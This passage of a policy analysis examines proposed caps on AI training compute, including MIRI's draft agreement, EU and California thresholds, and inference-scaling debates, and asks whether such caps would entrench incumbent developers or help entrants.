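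People could keep using models that predate the agreement, however much compute went into them, and could post-train them up to the 10^23 FLOP limit. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. Many of them are open-weight, so a government can prevent large modifications to them but not their use.

Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting limits below what countries already have. That treaty made naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, whereas the AI agreement would let owners keep their largest models. If the agreement made owners delete those models, it would set a common ceiling at 10^24 FLOP. Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, so a deletion order would work only on private models, and incumbents would lose the most.

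*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) called for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development before MIRI's draft did. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would set the limit higher than MIRI would. In *How to not build AGI* (2025), he wants governments to prohibit a runaway to superintelligence but only to manage the powerful general systems that already exist. He would enforce limits through the chips, for example by having them stop after a licensed amount of training until the regulator renews permission. A limit above existing base models would be a common ceiling for all developers.

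Existing laws let developers train above their compute thresholds if they accept additional duties. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, explains that the EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which face additional requirements. California's transparency rules use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, combined with a test of company revenue. Epoch AI's estimates put GPT-4o at or above the EU's threshold and V3 well below it. The EU's additional requirements therefore apply to the leaders, but not to a follower until it trains a base model of similar size.

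Other proposals would limit something besides training compute. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the company wants to measure models partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, so such a limit would closely resemble the performance ceiling that Pilz and colleagues analysed. A leader with secret training methods could reach the limit with less compute than its rivals but not exceed it. That would help followers more than a FLOP limit would, although RL can improve a model in ways that perplexity doesn't measure.

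In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable, perhaps to 15 per cent. Auditors would check each company's account of how it used its chips. Larsen and Dean estimate, without much confidence in the details, that such a rule starting in January 2027 would delay an AI-driven explosion in research by about a year. Under the rule, a company with ten times as many chips as its rival would keep a tenfold advantage in research compute. It might even extend its lead, because it could use the other 85 per cent to serve its many customers, while a start-up with few customers would have to rent out its spare chips or leave them idle.

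### One example under two limits

Suppose an incumbent has a base model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and an entrant has one trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. These are Epoch's estimates for o1 and R1, though Epoch calls the o1 figure speculative. They cover all training, but pretraining probably made up nearly all of it.

Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the entrant could train a new base with 25 times as much compute as its old one, while the incumbent could use only 2.5 times as much as it used for its own. If both trained at the cap, the incumbent's tenfold compute advantage would disappear. This would be expensive for the entrant, but not impossible. At the rate implied by DeepSeek's stated cost for V3, a 10^26 FLOP run would cost about $160 million and occupy about 37,000 chips of the same type for three months.

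A cap of 10^24 FLOP that spares existing models would have the opposite effect. Both companies would keep their bases, but neither could train another as large. The entrant's next base could use only a fortieth of the compute behind the incumbent's, so its training methods would have to become 40 times as efficient to match it. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is

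t = log(40) / log(g)

Scher and colleagues take g = 3 from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. MIRI says more recent data suggest a much faster trend but gives no figure, so the sixfold and sixteenfold rates below are only illustrations.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to a 40-fold gain | Time to a 4-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.4 years | 1.3 years |
| 6 times | 2.1 years | 0.8 years |
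| 16 times | 1.3 years | 0.5 years |

The 40-fold column assumes that the entrant starts with the methods the incumbent used, that compute and efficiency alone determine how good a base is, and that progress is steady and helps small runs as much as large ones. The first assumption is wrong for DeepSeek, because V3 was about as good as GPT-4o with perhaps a tenth of the compute. With V3's methods, a new base at the limit would need only a fourfold gain to match either model, which is why the table has a second column.

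Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, a gain that would ordinarily take about two years. Epoch also suspects that some inventions save more compute on larger runs, which would make them less useful to an entrant limited to 10^24 FLOP.

The MIRI agreement is designed to stop this progress. If training efficiency triples every year, the cluster needed to train a dangerous model shrinks by two-thirds each year, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research that makes training much more efficient. Any run above 10^22 FLOP could use only approved techniques, which MIRI expects to be those known before the agreement.

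An entrant could then benefit only from progress made before the agreement took effect. To match GPT-4o's base model under the cap, an entrant would need training methods 40 times as efficient as those available at GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Methods that improve threefold a year would reach that level by about September 2027, and at a sixfold rate they would have reached it by June 2026. If the agreement began before methods reached that level and the research restrictions worked, no new base model could match GPT-4o's, though some could if it began later. But incumbents have trained newer base models since GPT-4o, and the agreement would let them keep those too.

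### How the differences would change the outcome

During the slowdown, Google and xAI were still free to train larger base models, whereas a legal cap would have stopped them at the limit. Results from the slowdown therefore probably understate how much a cap would help whichever company is best at post-training.

A cap would also make all companies hold back together, so none would give rivals time to catch up by pausing alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei discusses Anthropic's voluntary steps, which include delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, to improve its security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called the delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to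 twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September 2026 as a reason for common standards.

Developers also expected the slowdown to end, and OpenAI prepared for larger runs. Under a permanent cap, incumbents would have no reason to do this and might adapt better. But a permanent cap would also make a new base model a safer investment for an entrant, because no rival could make it obsolete by training a larger one.

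A stronger reason to expect entrants to do worse under a lasting cap is that RL was cheap during the slowdown because it was new. If a law capped pretraining but not RL, the leaders would eventually spend far more on RL than they had ever spent on pretraining a base model, and followers would have to raise similar sums.

Entrants also relied on being allowed to train new base models. By outside estimates or the usual rule of thumb, V3, Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5 and Grok 3 all took more than 10^24 FLOP. A ceiling of 10^26 would have blocked only Grok 3, and perhaps only part of its training. The MIRI limit would have blocked all four, and companies without a strong base model would have had to build on whichever open-weight models already existed. The timing of such a law would then matter a lot. A freeze in summer 2024 would have given the incumbents little to protect, because the best open model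 was level with the best closed one, but a few months later OpenAI had a reasoning model that nobody else could match.

Chip supplies kept growing throughout the slowdown. If they also grew under a cap, more and cheaper chips would let more companies afford a training run at the limit. But the MIRI agreement would allow the coalition to hold chip production to replacements and modest expansion, and would restrict research into better chips. This would have little effect on training, because 1,000 of Nvidia's H100s could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in about 12 days on MIRI's assumptions. Serving customers takes many more chips, and the incumbents already own or rent most of the chips used for that. A limit on production would therefore make it harder for an entrant to turn a good model into a large business.

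Post-training was unrestricted during the slowdown, and most of the progress came from it. A limit of 10^23 FLOP would have ruled out much of that work. By the estimates above, Composer 2's training on top of its borrowed base model used about 90 times the limit. Ord puts Grok 4's post-training at about 10^26 FLOP, a thousand times the limit. R1 is a borderline case. If its post-training used chips as efficiently as V3's pretraining did, it took about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, but RL often leaves chips idle, so the true figure may have been below the limit.

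Such a tight limit would favour whoever had the best finished models on the day it took effect, and would stop companies from gaining an advantage afterwards by outspending their rivals. If 10^24 FLOP costs a million dollars, the largest legal post-training run costs about $100,000, which almost any company can afford. Heavy spending on RL therefore could not reduce the number of competitors, as Amodei predicted it would. Two companies that started from the same open-weight base would end up with similarly capable models, though perhaps both well behind the owner of a better private model.

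Regulators would have to check how companies divided and labeled their training. The limit applies to each run, so a developer might try to split one large run into several, though inspectors could refuse to approve the later ones. A cap on pretraining alone would be even easier to get around. Cursor continued the pretraining of Kimi K2.5 before applying RL, and a company could label that kind of work as pretraining or post-training, whichever the law didn't restrict. Scher and colleagues reduce this problem by counting pretraining, fine-tuning and RL all as training.

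### Whether inference defeats a training limit

A limit on training still lets developers spend more compute on each answer. Ord argues that this could undermine training thresholds. He cites earlier research which found that ten times more inference improves a model about as much as 3 to 10 times more pretraining. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the most the MIRI limit allows, might therefore match one trained with 10^27 FLOP by using 10,000 times as much inference.

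Few customers could pay for that much inference on every question, so Ord expects people to use it first on a small number of important tasks. He also accepts that current methods often reach a plateau, beyond which more compute doesn't help. But developers have been raising that plateau, and he notes that o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model.

The most capable models will probably still come from large training runs, because a model trained with more compute can use extra inference too. Ord suggests that regulators could keep a training threshold of 10^26 FLOP for most models and add a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models that developers have post-trained to use a lot of inference. They could also test what a model can do with a large inference budget, though that would make the rule less clear, and clarity is its main attraction.

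Ruiloba Portilla replied to Ord in August 2026, during his MIRI fellowship. They largely agree on how much extra inference is needed to replace training. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a tenfold reduction in training requires about 25 times more inference. At that rate, 10,000 times more inference would replace roughly a 700-fold increase in training, which is close to Ord's thousandfold. They disagree about whether a model can use that much inference. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off in every period he studied, and he concludes that this "slightly" weakens Ord's argument.

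The plateau is a good reason to doubt that developers could get around a threshold this way today, but a weaker basis for an agreement meant to last decades. Ruiloba Portilla found that newer models can generally use more tokens before levelling off, and his data leave out generating many answers and filtering them. The MIRI draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models also excludes those that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. Companies might therefore remain free to look for better ways to use inference while research on training was restricted.

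Ord also describes how developers could use inference to train better models. A model reasons at length to produce good answers, and the developer trains a new model to give equally good answers without the long reasoning. The new model then reasons at length to produce still better answers, and the cycle repeats. Google DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, this way. At each stage the program ran its current model thousands of times to search many moves ahead, and the next version learned to predict the results of the search. The final version's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The lower rating is still professional level.

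Language models may not improve in the same way, because most questions have no clear winner as a game of Go does. Ord points out that no developer has been seen to succeed with the method. Ruiloba Portilla finds this argument harder to dismiss than the one about answering customers' questions, because the conditions for such a cycle are already in place. Developers now train smaller models on more data, which makes inference cheaper, and he estimates that the cost of running one popular set of benchmarks falls about 73-fold a year. (That estimate is very uncertain, and another way of averaging his data gives 27-fold.)

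If the cycle works, it would help incumbents most under a pretraining cap, because the company with the best model would start with the best training data. The MIRI agreement would probably prevent this, since it counts repeated self-play as training and limits any further training of existing models, but a cap on pretraining alone would not.

### Whether a cap would entrench incumbents

People who argue that regulation protects incumbents usually point to who can afford to comply and who writes the rules. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, responded to Amodei's November essay with an argument of this kind. Amodei wants Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help to build its successors. Le Pogam argues that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams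 let those companies write the rules and shut everyone else out.

Le Pogam's argument is a poor guide to the direct effect of this rule, because a waiting period for frontier models slows the leaders and gives followers time to catch up. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests a much longer delay, perhaps nine months, which would slow the leaders even more. But Le Pogam's concern about who writes the rules applies well to a compute cap. Who benefits depends largely on whether the limit is 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP and whether companies may keep models that exceed it. Incumbents would have a strong incentive to lobby for a low limit that exempted their own models.

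AI models have been expensive to develop but cheap to serve to each extra customer, which favours a few large sellers. Ord thinks smaller companies may be able to compete if pretraining stops growing and the next hundredfold increase in compute goes into inference, because serving customers would then become the main cost.

Suppose two companies each spend $100 million on a model and $10 a year on inference for each customer. The incumbent has 10 million customers and the entrant has 1 million. In the first year, the incumbent's total cost is $20 per customer and the entrant's is $110. If each customer needs a hundred times as much inference, the costs become $1,010 and $1,100. The entrant's cost per customer goes from more than five times the incumbent's to only 9 per cent above it.

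However, the entrant in this example now has to spend $1 billion a year on inference. Ord's argument therefore holds only if entrants can rent chips at about the same price as incumbents, which is less likely if the law also limits chip production. Ord also notes that customers who can pay for more inference will get better results. OpenAI's revenue grew almost in proportion to its computing capacity in 2024 and 2025, which suggests that chips were already an important advantage.

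Scher and colleagues don't expect their agreement to preserve the current ranking of countries, and they list the loss of America's technological lead among its downsides. American companies could keep their best models under the freeze, but those models would stop improving, and followers could still learn from them with little compute. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's solutions took DeepSeek roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. That is below the level at which the agreement would require approval, or even monitoring.

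Followers would also gain less from copying over time. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American developers would slow Chinese developers too, who would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. Under a freeze, followers could copy what the leaders' models can already do, but there would be no better models to copy later. Distillation transfers mathematical reasoning much more easily than broad factual knowledge, so the incumbents' advantage would last longest in tasks that depend on the factual knowledge stored in a large base model.
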